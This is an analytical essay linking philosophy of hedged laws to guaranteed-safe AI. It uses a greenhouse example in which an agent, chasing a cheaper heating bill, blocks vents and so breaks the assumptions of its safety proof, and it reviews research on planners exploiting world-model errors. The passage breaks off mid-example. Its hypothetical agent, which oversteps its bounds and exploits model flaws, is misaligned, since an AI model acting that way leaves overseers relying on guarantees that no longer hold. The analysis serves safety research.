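# Capable AI agents as disturbing factors: when an agent can break the conditions its safety guarantee assumes

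## What are shielding conditions, and why do safety guarantees depend on them?

Most regularities that people rely on hold only as long as nothing interferes. Turning the ignition key starts the car, unless the battery is flat. Planets move in ellipses, unless another large body pulls on them. Philosophers of science call such a generalization a *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") law, or more plainly a *hedged law*. Hedged laws matter to AI safety because several research groups want to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay within safe limits. Such a proof starts from a mathematical description of the world, and nearly all the regularities in that description are hedged, so the proof depends on whatever keeps interference out.

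### Hedged laws and what disturbs them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011), a survey of the philosophical debate, uses the example of an ignition key. Drivers rely every day on the rule that turning the key starts the car, and they know that it has exceptions, such as an empty tank or a cable that a marten has chewed through. Each of these is a *disturbing factor*, or interferer, meaning something whose presence makes a hedged law fail in a particular case.

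Kepler's first law is the standard example from physics. Mars follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and Newton showed which force produces that path. The ellipse follows if two bodies attract each other with a force that weakens with the square of their distance, and if no additional massive body or other influence disturbs the motion. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright calls the second requirement a *shielding condition*, because it keeps out factors that would disrupt the regularity (*Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, a chapter of her book *The Dappled World*). The solar system meets the condition only roughly, since the planets pull on one another and their orbits typically deviate from perfect ellipses. (In reinforcement learning, "shield" has a different meaning, a filter on an agent's actions.)

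Uranus deviated from its predicted orbit in a way the known planets did not explain, and the search for a cause led to the discovery of Neptune. The physicist Richard Feynman, whom Cartwright quotes, took this as a triumph for Newton's law, since anyone who trusts the law can use a discrepancy to find something new. Cartwright thinks the episode shows that astronomers had misdescribed the circumstances, and that finding Neptune amounted to revising the shielding conditions. On either reading, the astronomers learned from a failed prediction that the list of bodies in their model was incomplete.

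Cartwright's wider claim is that every reliable regularity comes from a "nomological" (law-producing) machine, which has parts in a fixed enough arrangement, with stable enough capacities, in a stable enough environment. The right parts in the right arrangement are not sufficient, because something else may stop the machine from working. Even a force acting on a mass will not produce the textbook acceleration if the wind is blowing too hard. Cartwright's *Introduction*, a short summary of the book, explains that engineers model the influences they know how to model and screen out the rest. This shielding is why a microchip behaves as the theory predicts, and the regularity is less reliable where the shielding is imperfect.

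One can reject a good part of this picture and still need shielding conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two claims. The first is that whoever applies a theory to a particular case assumes that no factors are at work except those taken into account. The philosopher Carl Hempel called this assumption a proviso. The second, which is disputed, is that the laws themselves contain a hidden exception clause, even in fundamental physics. The first claim is enough for safety guarantees, because a guarantee concerns a particular machine in a particular place, and whoever applies a model to that machine has to assume the proviso.

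### Listing the disturbing factors, or only saying that there are none

The phrase "other things being equal" is slightly misleading. A planet's orbit is an ellipse only if other large bodies are absent, not if their pull merely stays the same from year to year. Cartwright suggests reading the phrase as "other things being right". There are two ways to write down what "right" means, and the difference matters for what follows.

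A *definite* clause lists the disturbing factors it excludes. The hedged law "As are Bs" then has a strict completion, "everything that is A and satisfies C is B", where C is a fully stated condition. An *indefinite* clause rules out all interference without listing what could interfere. The Encyclopedia's example is "birds can fly". Penguins, broken wings, oiled feathers and closed cages are all exceptions, and any finite list of exceptions will miss some birds that cannot fly.

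Physics has the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1961 example from the philosophers Canfield and Lehrer. A thread breaks if it carries a weight greater than its tensile strength, but if a magnet held above the weight cancels the load, the thread survives. One can add "and no magnet is present" to the law, but the law would also have to mention every other thing that could hold the weight up. Canfield and Lehrer argued that any attempt to define the clause away leads to a regress of further clauses.

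Philosophers treat this as a dilemma for hedged laws. If the law is read as having no exceptions, or only a short list of them, it is usually false, because an unlisted factor eventually turns up. If it is read with an indefinite clause, it risks being empty, because "As are Bs, if nothing interferes" comes close to "As are Bs, except when they aren't". Marc Lange illustrates the empty version with a runner who claims to be able to run a four-minute mile. After each failure the runner reveals another proviso (not on this track, not on sunny Tuesdays in March), until it is clear that the original claim committed the runner to nothing.

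Philosophers have offered several ways out, and two of them are instructive because they work tolerably well for science and badly for safety.

Pietroski and Rey compare the clause to a cheque. Whoever asserts the law promises that some factor will explain any exception, and that there will be evidence for this factor apart from the exception itself. Critics reply that this promise is too easy to keep. "Other things being equal, all spherical bodies conduct electricity" passes the test, because the molecular structure of a wooden ball explains why it doesn't conduct. Safety guarantees face a more basic problem, because the explanation is required only after the exception. An engineer could keep the promise by explaining exactly why a reactor overheated, without having done anything to prevent it.

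Lange proposes that scientists in a field share a working knowledge of which disturbing factors to worry about. They attend to the ones that arise often enough, and cause large enough deviations, to matter for their purposes. For example, a comet that destroyed all life on Earth would upset the law of supply and demand, but economists can reasonably ignore that possibility. This seems a fair account of how people use hedged laws, but it depends on rare disturbances staying rare and on an occasional exception being acceptable for the purpose at hand.

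### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave a common name and framework to a family of proposals for proving AI systems safe. They want a quantitative guarantee rather than a good test record, because people who attack a system to find its faults can miss serious ones, and good test results carry over to real use only if the inputs are similar. They build this guarantee from three parts.

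- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it. It answers the question of what would happen if the system produced a given output.
- The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable, stated in the terms of the world model.
- The *verifier* produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

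The certificate may be a full proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a bound with more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues do not require that the AI system be built in a particular way or that anyone understand its inner workings. The guarantee holds if the verifier can establish that the system's outputs satisfy the specification. This is a large part of the approach's appeal, since nobody can currently determine a large neural network's intentions from its weights.

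The guarantee holds only "relative to the world model". The verifier proves that if the world behaves as the model allows, the system is safe. If the world behaves differently, the system can do harm even when the proof is flawless. The guarantee is therefore a hedged law, and its shielding condition is that the model is accurate in the case at hand.

Dalrymple and colleagues write that a world model makes the designers' assumptions explicit, and that those assumptions "may hold only part of the time". They grade world models from level 0, where there is no model and the assumptions are implicit in the training data, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and needs no model. Level 5 would remove the reliance on these assumptions, but it is out of reach for anything that involves, say, human behaviour. At level 4, the model is a provably sound simplification of the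 laws of physics. Even at level 4, they add a shielding condition to the specification, requiring that the system does not move outside the domains in which the physical theories are known to be accurate.

Most current work is far from level 4. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international agenda for safety research, includes guaranteed safety by design, with the caveat that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct". The term "world model" can also cause confusion because it has a second meaning, the internal picture of its surroundings that an AI system learns from data. Zou (2026) points out in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that these learned models predict well but often leave out the operating assumptions and limits on which a safety claim depends.

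Better proof tools will probably make the assumptions more important. The British research agency ARIA has committed £59 million to *Safeguarded AI*, a programme that aims to have many AI agents write formal proofs quickly. In the revised plan of May 2026, programme director Ammann expects that as proof-writing scales up, trust will increasingly rest on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions. A proof checker can verify a proof, but it can't check whether the model fits the building, power grid or people in question. People disagree about how far such programmes can address this problem.

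### A greenhouse that stays below 40 °C

Suppose that an AI agent runs a greenhouse, and that the plants die if the air gets hotter than 40 °C. The heater warms the air, and heat leaks out through the glass and the vents, faster the warmer it is inside compared with outside. If the heater runs at constant power, the temperature settles where the two balance:

steady temperature = outdoor temperature + heater power / heat-loss coefficient

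The heat-loss coefficient is the number of watts that escape for each degree the inside is warmer than the outside. Suppose it is 200 W/K, the heater delivers at most 3 kW, and the outdoor temperature is at most 25 °C. The highest possible steady indoor temperature is then 25 + 3,000/200 = 40 °C.

An agent may of course switch the heater up and down all day, so the formula for constant power doesn't settle the matter. The full model is an equation for the rate of change:

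heat capacity × rate of temperature change = heater power − 200 W/K × (inside − outside temperature)

When the inside is at 40 °C, it is at least 15 degrees warmer than outside, so at least 3,000 W escape. The heater supplies at most 3,000 W, so the right-hand side is zero or negative and the temperature cannot rise further. If the temperature starts below 40 °C, it never exceeds that.

This example has all three parts of the scheme: the equation with its three limits is the world model, "never above 40 °C" is the safety specification, and the heat-balance argument serves as the verifier. The result is also strong in the way Dalrymple and colleagues want, because it covers every possible sequence of heater settings. It therefore doesn't depend on the agent's ability or intentions, or on anybody understanding how the agent chooses.

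Now for what the argument silently assumes.

The figure of 200 W/K applies only when air is moving through the greenhouse's vents. If leaves or a sheet of plastic block them and the coefficient falls to 120 W/K, the same heater on the same day can bring the air to 25 + 3,000/120 = 50 °C.

It assumes no other source of heat, since the equation counts only the heater's power as incoming heat. Adding a kilowatt of grow lamps raises the limit to 45 °C. Strictly, the assumption also rules out sunshine, the main source of heat in most real greenhouses, so the example describes a greenhouse at night or under blackout screens.

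The guarantee also assumes accurate sensors. Thermometers don't appear in the algebra, but people need them to check that the indoor air started below 40 °C and that the outside air is no warmer than 25 °C. If the indoor sensor reads five degrees too low, a greenhouse at 43 °C shows as 38 °C, and the guarantee seems to apply when it doesn't.

The limits on outdoor temperature, heater power and heat loss are definite conditions that someone has written down and someone else can check. "No other heat source" is closer to "nothing interferes", because it covers lamps, rotting compost, a fire next door and anything else that gives off heat. This brings back the dilemma from philosophy. "This greenhouse never passes 40 °C" is false, because the vents will clog some day. Adding "unless something happens that the model leaves out" makes the claim true, but the owner learns very little from it. A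 useful guarantee needs assumptions that are specific enough to check and complete enough to rely on. Engineers have a standard form for stating assumptions next to the promise that depends on them, the assume-guarantee contract, but they still have to work out which assumptions to include.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple way to include doubt about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model will be safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose each step is an hour and the chance of a blocked vent, a stray heat source or a faulty sensor is one in 100,000 per hour. Over a year of 8,760 hours, the guarantee then holds with a probability of about 92%. This figure is valid only if ε bounds how often the assumptions fail while this agent is running the greenhouse.

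So far the agent appears in the model only through the heater power, and the proof covers everything the agent can do with the heater. But an agent that runs a greenhouse will probably do more than that. It may open and close the vents to control humidity, switch on lamps to speed up growth, or recalibrate the sensors when they drift. Dalrymple and colleagues say that using powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, and that designers should assume the conditions will shift. The proof says that the air stays below 40 °C as long as the vents are clear, nothing else gives off heat and the sensor is accurate. It doesn't cover what happens if the agent changes one of these conditions.

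## Is a capable agent a disturbing factor of a special kind?

Suppose the greenhouse agent can also move objects, and its objective is to keep the plants at 20 °C as cheaply as possible. When it is 5 °C outside, the greenhouse loses 15 K × 200 W/K = 3,000 W, so the heater has to run at full power. If the agent stacks crates against the vents, the heat loss halves to 100 W/K and 1,500 W is enough. An agent that looks for ways to cut the heating bill therefore has a good reason to stack the crates, unrelated to the 40 °C limit.

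The crates are still there when the weather turns warm. One evening it is 25 °C outside and the heater runs at full power, because a switch has stuck or the agent wants to dry the air. The steady temperature is now 25 + 3,000/100 = 55 °C. If the greenhouse takes a megajoule to warm by one degree and starts the evening at 25 °C, it passes 40 °C in just under two hours. Every step of the original proof is correct, but the proof assumed 200 W/K, and the actual figure is now 100 W/K.

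### The argument, premise by premise

The case generalizes to an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. The guarantee rests on regularities that hold only while something keeps disturbing factors out.
2. Some of the agent's actions can remove that shielding.
3. The agent picks its actions for their effects, so it removes the shielding whenever that serves its objective and it can find the way.
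4. So a failure of the shielding is not an accident that happens independently of the guarantee.

Whether an agent can remove the shielding its safety guarantee assumes has to be checked for each system. A chess program that only outputs moves has no means of doing this, while an agent that controls a building, writes software or gives instructions to staff has many.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the agent picks actions for their effects. A marten that chews through an ignition cable doesn't do it to stop the car from starting, so car owners can treat martens as they treat rust, by asking how often the damage occurs. But a person who wants to keep the car in the garage will look for a cable to cut, and will let down the tyres if the cable is armoured. An agent can pose the same problem without being hostile or even knowing that a guarantee exists, as long as it has a goal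 that is easier to achieve with the shielding gone.

On a colder night, when it is 0 °C outside and the vents are clear, 3 kW keeps the greenhouse at only 15 °C. An agent that can't exceed 3 kW can reach its target of 20 °C only by cutting the heat loss. So the limit on heater power, which the proof relies on, also gives the agent a reason to block the vents with crates. Falling leaves can block a vent too, but the limit on heater power plays no part in that.

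This spoils the earlier estimate of a 92% chance that the guarantee holds for a year, which used a failure rate suited to leaves and faulty sensors. Once the agent has discovered that crates save money, the vents will be blocked on every cold night. (Optimization can also single out a model's errors, which is a related problem with its own mathematics.)

The argument doesn't show that the guarantee will fail. The agent will leave the vents clear if blocking them wouldn't help it get anything it wants, or if it never thinks of blocking them. But capability still affects safety, because a more capable agent finds more ways to get what it wants, and some of them involve breaking the conditions that the proof assumes.

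### A theory of stars that leaves out life

This problem came up in several fields before anyone tried to prove AI systems safe. The most extreme example comes from the physicist Deutsch, in *The Fabric of Reality*. According to the theory of stellar evolution, the Sun will shine steadily for about five billion years, then swell to about a hundred times its present diameter and engulf the Earth. If our descendants are still here, they may want to prevent this, which would broadly require removing matter from the Sun. Deutsch sees nothing in known physics that rules it out. If they succeeded, the theory would give "entirely the wrong answer" for the Sun, because it accounts for gravity, nuclear forces and radiation pressure but not life.

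Deutsch doesn't predict that anyone will do this, since people may emigrate, refrigerate the Earth or die out first. He claims that the Sun's future depends on what our descendants know and how they choose to use it, so nobody can predict that future without taking a view on the future of knowledge. Even the assumption that humanity will be extinct by then is a theory about human affairs, and it doesn't follow from the laws of physics.

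A forecast of how many stars of each colour the Galaxy contains likewise assumes that intelligent beings have not been switching off too many of them. Deutsch adds that an anomaly in the count could be evidence of such beings, much as irregularities in Uranus's orbit were evidence of Neptune.

This precedent has an obvious weakness, since nobody has ever deliberately removed matter from the Sun, but it clearly shows the kind of failure at issue. Every law of physics would hold throughout the rescue of the Earth, but the forecast would fail because it depended on a shielding condition ("and nobody interferes") that astronomers had no reason to write down.

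### Evolution makes rules and breaks them

There are already cases of this in biology. Beatty (1995) argued in *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis* that there are no laws of biology, because any generalization about living things either belongs to mathematics, physics or chemistry, or describes an outcome of evolution that could have been otherwise. Natural selection makes rules by eliminating the exceptions, and it can later undo those rules.

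Beatty's main example is Mendel's first law, which holds that half of a sexual organism's eggs or sperm carry one member of each pair of genes, and half carry the other. But genes also influence how organisms make eggs and sperm, so mutation and selection can change the 50:50 ratio as they can any other trait. Many species already have genes that bias the split and end up in more than half of the eggs or sperm.

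Beatty's stronger point is that the same pressure can produce different results. Under Bergmann's rule, warm-blooded animals of a given species tend to be larger in colder climates, because a large body loses heat more slowly for its size. The rule has many exceptions because thicker fur and burrowing also keep animals warm. Blocking one route to a goal may fail to protect a guarantee for a similar reason. If the owner bolts down the crates, the agent can still hang a plastic sheet over the vents.

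Sober (1997), in *Two Outbreaks of Lawlessness in Recent Philosophy of Biology*, replied that Beatty's examples don't establish lawlessness. If a set of initial conditions I caused the rule "if P then Q" to hold, the rule is contingent on I. But nothing in Beatty's argument shows that the statement "if I obtains at one time, then the rule will hold thereafter" is also contingent. Sober borrows an illustration from the philosopher Martin Carrier, the law that a body near the Earth's surface falls with constant acceleration if only gravity acts on it. Parachutists fall differently, but they don't refute the law because they don't meet its condition.

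Sober seems right about this, and Beatty partly agrees. He accepts that a law with enough conditions written into it might become *inapplicable* through evolution without becoming false. The dispute about the word "law" has continued. Brandon (1997), in *Does Biology Have Laws?*, defended a weaker thesis than Beatty's, and Creath (2023), in *Biology as involving laws and inconceivable without them*, argued that evolutionary theory does contain statistical laws.

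The difference between a false claim and an inapplicable one matters much less for a safety guarantee than it does in philosophy. Like the law of free fall, the greenhouse proof can be inapplicable without being false. With crates against the vents, "if the heat-loss coefficient is at least 200 W/K, the air stays below 40 °C" is still true, but the coefficient is now lower than that and the plants die. Sober's reply suggests repairing the guarantee by stating the conditions under which the coefficient stays at or above 200 W/K, which would have to include what the agent does.

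Evolution also differs from an agent in that it has no foresight. Mutations arise whether or not they would be useful, and selection keeps the useful ones afterwards, so it can take many generations to break a rule. An agent that can work out in advance how the crates would affect the heating bill could break one in an afternoon.

### Regularities that people exploit

People do look ahead, and regularities in their behaviour tend to be short-lived. Rosenberg (2014), in *From Rational Choice to Reflexivity*, holds that economics can learn most about its failings from Darwin. On the Darwinian view, each person's strategy is part of the environment in which everyone else's strategy has to succeed. A stable pattern therefore gives others something to exploit, and exploiting it usually changes it. If shares reliably rose every January, traders would buy in December and the rise would shrink. Arms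 races between species work the same way, except that no one plans the moves.

Writers on economics call a related idea *reflexivity*. As Beinhocker (2014) describes it, people are embedded in the system they are trying to understand, and their actions change its path. *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle* (Soros, 2014) credits several predecessors, including the sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies. In these, people react to the forecast itself, as when a rumour that a bank will fail causes a run on it. The greenhouse agent is a simpler case, because it responds only to the price of heat.

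The closest precedent is an argument the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976 in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique*. Governments were using statistical models fitted to past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that the numbers in those models partly reflect how people behaved under the old policy. When the policy changes, people behave differently, and the numbers change too.

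The usual illustration is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that the truth is

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

with everything in per cent, and that people have long expected inflation of 2%. An economist who looks at the data finds that unemployment falls by half a point for each extra point of inflation. The government therefore raises inflation to 6% and expects unemployment of 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 3%. For a while it gets this. Then workers and firms notice, expect 6%, and build it into wages and prices. The bracket goes back to zero and unemployment returns to 5%.

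The economist measured the slope correctly, but the trade-off held only while expectations stayed at 2%, and they stayed there only because nobody had tried to exploit the trade-off. The greenhouse's 200 W/K may depend on past behaviour in the same way, because it was measured while a gardener ran the greenhouse and kept the vents clear out of habit. Handing the greenhouse to an agent with a different objective is a change of policy, and the old measurements don't show what the coefficient will be afterwards.

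Workers who ask for higher wages are protecting their incomes, and they break an economist's model only as a side effect. The Lucas critique fits the argument about agents better than the Sun or evolution does, because it involves foresight and self-interest but requires no malice or feats of engineering.

### Does "or something like that" cover an interference nobody has seen?

Perhaps a guarantee could deal with all this through an open clause, as in "the air stays below 40 °C unless leaves, plastic sheeting *or something like that* blocks the vents". Philosophers have worried that such clauses are empty. Lange (2002), in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, argues that they can have a definite meaning, because people who understand the listed exceptions also understand what would count as similar to them.

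The main example is the chemical law that any compound contains its elements in fixed proportions by mass. Ruby is an exception because it is a continuous network of aluminium and oxygen atoms in which chromium atoms randomly replace some of the aluminium. Polyoxyethylene is another because its chain molecules vary in length, and the groups at their ends make up a smaller share of a longer chain. Writing the clause as "unless the compound is a network solid or a polymer" would cover both but miss DNA. DNA isn't a network solid, because it comes as separate molecules, and strictly speaking it isn't a polymer, because its units are not all identical. But its composition varies for the same reasons, since its units can replace one another and its length can differ. A chemist who knows why ruby and polyoxyethylene are exceptions can therefore see that DNA is one too.

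Lange also requires that a person be able to justify calling something a disturbing factor without first checking whether the law failed. This requirement is important for safety. The crates meet it because anyone who knows why leaves on the vents are a problem can see, before the thermometer reading changes, that crates would be one too.

So the open clause covers the crates, but only in the sense that people would classify them correctly once somebody had mentioned or seen them. Lange's account explains how people judge a factor they have been told about or have seen. The greenhouse owner needs disturbing factors to be absent, including those that have occurred to nobody except the agent.

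The harder case is an interference that works in an unfamiliar way. Photographers in the 1890s knew that a plate wrapped in black paper stays unexposed unless the paper is torn or too thin, or something like that. In 1896 Henri Becquerel found that uranium salts fogged plates through the paper. Uranium spoils the plate as a tear does, but it works differently, and before Becquerel's discovery nobody had a reason to keep it away from their plates. Photographers could have identified it as a disturbing factor only by developing the plate, which Lange's requirement rules out.

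An indefinite clause, which describes interference by its effect ("nothing that reduces the heat loss"), covers unknown cases, while a definite clause, which describes it by its mechanism ("nothing in front of the vents"), covers only the mechanisms that people know about. For familiar materials and ordinary agents, the two may cover much the same cases. The difference grows as the agent gets better at finding mechanisms that its designers don't know.

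The sciences can also tolerate open clauses because a science can leave some disturbances outside its subject. Lange discusses a rule from island biogeography, the study of species on separate patches of habitat. The number of species S on an island grows with its area A as S = cA^z, where c and z are constants for the kind of animal and the group of islands. With z at 0.3, a typical value, an island ten times as large has about twice as many species. Someone could break the rule by shipping in a few hundred species of beetle. Lange replies that deliberate human intervention lies outside the field's concerns, so the rule can be a law *of island biogeography* even if it fails under such intervention. Ecologists are entitled to limit their subject in this way, but a guarantee about an agent can't exclude the agent's deliberate interventions, since they are what it is supposed to make safe.

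### Objections

A physicist may think this discussion is exaggerated, because the agent is one more physical cause. Crates obey the same thermodynamics as leaves, and the equation for the greenhouse is the same no matter who put them there.

All of this is true, but capable agents differ from other disturbing factors in how we can decide whether to leave them out of a model. An astronomer can ignore a small asteroid when calculating the orbit of Mars, because the asteroid's mass and distance limit its effect. Size is a poor guide to what an intelligent agent can do. Deutsch estimates that all the people alive in the third century BC together weighed about ten million tonnes, and that the Great Wall of China, which he dates to that time, weighs about three hundred million. Life gets its effects, in Deutsch's phrase, "by being more knowledgeable". The frequency of past disturbances is also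 a poor guide, because an agent may do something for the first time as soon as it becomes worthwhile.

The objection does establish a limit, because agents can't create energy. If nothing can get into the greenhouse and the wires carry at most 3 kW, the agent can't add more than 3 kW of heat, however ingenious it is. Where a proof relies only on such limits, an intelligent cause is no worse than any other. The trouble comes from the other assumptions, and most models of useful size have many of them.

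Another objection is that, by definition, something is a disturbing factor only in relation to a model that leaves it out. If the model includes the agent and everything it can do to the vents, the agent is no longer a disturbing factor. Lucas recommended this kind of solution for economics. He proposed modeling people's tastes and the available technology, and deriving from these how people would respond to a new policy.

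This works for the crates. If the agent can lower the heat loss only as far as 100 W/K, at least 15 × 100 = 1,500 W escape when it is 40 °C inside and 25 °C outside. A heater limited to 1,500 W therefore keeps the air below 40 °C whatever the agent does with the crates. The new guarantee is as good as the old one and needs one fewer assumption.

It also limits how much heating the agent can do. The safe heater power is 15 degrees times the *lowest* heat loss that the agent can bring about. If the agent might also line the walls with insulation and get down to 20 W/K, the limit is 300 W, which warms the greenhouse by only a degree and a half when the vents are clear. The guarantee therefore permits less power as the model includes more ways for the agent to reduce heat loss. Modelling what the agent *will* do, instead of everything it could do, might avoid this, but people have a limited ability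 to predict an agent more inventive than themselves. Someone also still has to know that no method of insulation the agent might find would bring the heat loss below 20 W/K.

So the objection is right about the wording, and it improves the argument. An agent is a disturbing factor only when it can do more than the model allows for. Greater capability tends to widen that gap unless the model or the restrictions on the agent keep up.

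The last objection is that agents also build and maintain shielding. Most of the reliable regularities in everyday life exist because people maintain them, for example by servicing brakes and clearing gutters. Deutsch similarly describes living organisms as precisely controlling their own bodies so that outside events affect the copying of their genes as little as possible. A capable agent in a greenhouse could sweep leaves off the vents every morning, notice a drifting sensor within minutes and order a spare heater before the old one fails. The greenhouse might well be safer with the agent than without it.

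A fair comparison has to count that benefit, but an organism protects the conditions that its own genes need. Deutsch notes that living things produced all the oxygen in the atmosphere as a side effect of copying their genes. The lack of oxygen had been a shielding condition for microbes that oxygen poisons, and the organisms that released the oxygen gained nothing by preserving that condition. The greenhouse agent will likewise sweep the vents if clear vents serve its objective, but clear vents don't serve that objective on cold nights.

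One can try to fix this by making clear vents part of the agent's objective. If that succeeds, the agent will maintain the shielding, but the guarantee will then depend on the agent having that objective and continuing to act on it. The original proof held whatever the agent's objective was. A guarantee loses that advantage when it relies on the agent to maintain its shielding, and its owner must again ask what the agent intends.

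## How does optimization find the places where a model fails?

An agent can rely on a model's errors without knowing they exist. It only has to compare many plans and choose the one with the best score. A plan can score well because it is good or because the model is wrong about it, and a longer search finds more plans of both kinds.

Suppose the greenhouse owner replaces the heat-balance equation with a model fitted to past temperature records. Given a plan for the week's heating, lighting and watering, the model predicts the highest temperature the air will reach. Its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 °C, so about two thirds of its predictions are right to within a degree. If a plan would really reach 41 °C, one degree over the limit, the model passes it as safe only when the prediction is more than a degree too low. This happens 16% of the time, so the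 model rejects 84% of such plans.

But suppose the agent has 100 plans like this, with independent prediction errors, and picks the one with the lowest predicted temperature. The probability that the model rejects all 100 is 0.84^100, or less than one in 30 million, so the agent will almost certainly find a plan that passes, and that plan will still reach 41 °C.

### The optimizer's curse

A model's estimates can be right on average for each plan and still be too high on average for the plan the agent chooses, because the agent is more likely to choose a plan whose estimate is too high. Decision analysts know this effect from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

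The size of the effect is easy to work out for N equally good plans whose errors are independent and normal. The agent chooses the plan with the largest error in its favour. Counting in standard deviations, let Φ(x) be the probability that a single error is below x, and φ(x) the height of the bell curve at x. The probability density for one error to equal x while the other N − 1 are smaller is N φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1), so

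average overrating of the chosen plan = ∫ x · N φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

This comes to 0.85 standard deviations for three plans, about 2.5 for 100 and about 4.9 for a million. In the greenhouse, the best of 100 plans would have a predicted peak of about 38.5 °C, and the best of a million about 36.1 °C. Every plan's actual peak is 41 °C, so a longer search only makes the chosen plan look safer.

A common approximation, √(2 ln N), gives somewhat high values of 3.0 for 100 plans and 5.3 for a million. The overrating grows slowly, since ten thousand times as many plans only about double it. It grows this slowly because very large errors are extremely rare under the normal distribution. If the errors follow a double exponential (Laplace) distribution with the same standard deviation, large errors are more common, and the overrating is about 3.2 for 100 plans and 9.7 for a million. Learned models may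 well be closer to this case, because they tend to be accurate near their training data and sometimes badly wrong elsewhere.

### What changes when plans share errors or differ in quality

Real plans have much in common, so the model's errors about them are correlated. If 90% of the variance of the error is common to all 100 plans, the part that differs between plans has a standard deviation of √0.1, or 0.32, and the chosen plan is overrated by about 0.8 instead of 2.5. The common part can't affect the choice because it moves every prediction by the same amount. It still matters for a safety limit, because if leaves cover the vents, every plan runs hotter than predicted.

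In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured the scoring error in models that predict from camera images what a robot's actions will lead to. Before further training, 35–83% of the variance in this error came from a constant shared by all the candidate plans in a given situation, which does not affect how the plans rank. Further training could therefore improve the predictions without improving the choice of plan. In one cube-moving task, it reduced prediction error by 23% but did not detectably improve the plans the planner selected.

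The curse also weakens when some plans really are better than others. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives figures for three options whose true values are a fixed distance apart. When that distance is zero, the chosen option is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations of the error. This falls to 0.54 at a distance of one standard deviation and to 0.21 at two, when the best-looking option is the best one 92% of the time. (The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 for these two distances because of a simulation error.) This helps less in a large search because the top of a long list usually contains many plans that are nearly tied.

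Optimizing an imperfect model is therefore often worthwhile. If the true values of 100 plans vary as much as the model's errors do, the plan with the highest prediction looks about 3.5 standard deviations better than average, and half of that advantage is real. But a safety guarantee usually relies on the predicted value, which also includes the half that is error.

### The planner is wrong about the world

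Optimization can exploit the agent's mistakes about what its actions will do, or the designers' mistakes when the agent is right.

The classic example of a planner misled by its model is in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). They recorded 10,000 random plays of a video game in which the player scores by surviving monsters' fireballs for up to 2,100 time steps. They trained a neural network on these recordings to imitate the game, then trained a small controller, with 1,088 adjustable numbers, entirely inside the imitation.

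In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters in the imitation game from firing, or that made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller also had access to the imitation's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find.

A "temperature" setting controls how random the imitation is. At a temperature of 0.10, controllers scored 2,086 in the imitation and 193 in the real game, where random play scored 210. At such a low temperature, the imitation monsters never fire whatever the controller does, so nothing in the imitation rewards learning to dodge. This is slightly different from the problem of the vanishing fireballs. More randomness made the imitation's errors harder to exploit. At 1.15, the controllers scored 918 in the imitation and 1,092 in the game, but at 1.30 the imitation became too hard and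 the score in the game fell to 753.

Current world models have the same weakness in some cases. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied planners that try thousands of action sequences in a learned model and keep the one whose predicted result looks most like a picture of the goal. Such a planner fails either because it never tried a good plan or because it tried one but scored a bad plan higher. To tell which had happened, the researchers had the planner score a plan they knew would work.

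On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the planner's top-scoring plan failed on 68 of 112 tasks. In all 68, the real outcome was further from the goal than predicted, by a median factor of 2.3. The scoring rule would rank a success above a failure 94% of the time if given the real outcomes, but it did so only 54% of the time with the predicted outcomes, where chance would be 50%. Making the search four times larger improved the predicted score on 108 of the 112 tasks but did not clearly increase successes. They went from 45 to 43 with one world model and from 27 to 34 with another, a rise that could easily be chance.

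PushT, a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, gave the opposite result. In most failures there, the planner would have ranked the working plan above the one it chose, but its search missed that plan, and a larger search helped. The main cause of failure changed when Jia and colleagues stored the model's numbers less precisely. For one model, the share of failures caused by ranking a bad plan above a working one rose from 22% at full precision to 91% at four bits per number. Whether more search helps or harms therefore depends on how large the model's errors are compared with the real differences between plans.

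*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that every planner it tested predicted a higher return than it achieved, and that the gap was nearly the same for all of them. Its main method, which adds gradient-based optimization to random sampling, showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling alone did. Much of the overestimate came from how the value estimates were fitted, so an optimistic prediction does not by itself show that the search caused the optimism.

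In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026) call a model exploitable if it reverses the true ranking of some pair of policies (rules for choosing actions). They prove that if the agent may use any policy, including ones that change over time, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or all policies have equal value in the model or in reality. The result is limited because the reversed pair might differ very little in value and the agent might never consider either policy. For a looser definition that tolerates small reversals, they derive a planning horizon within which exploitation can't occur.

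### The designers are wrong about the world

In 1996 Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by software. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using a 10-by-10-cell corner of the chip. Each candidate was an 1,800-bit string that set the wiring. In each of about 5,000 generations, a computer loaded 50 candidates one at a time onto the real chip, played them the tones, and kept and recombined the better ones.

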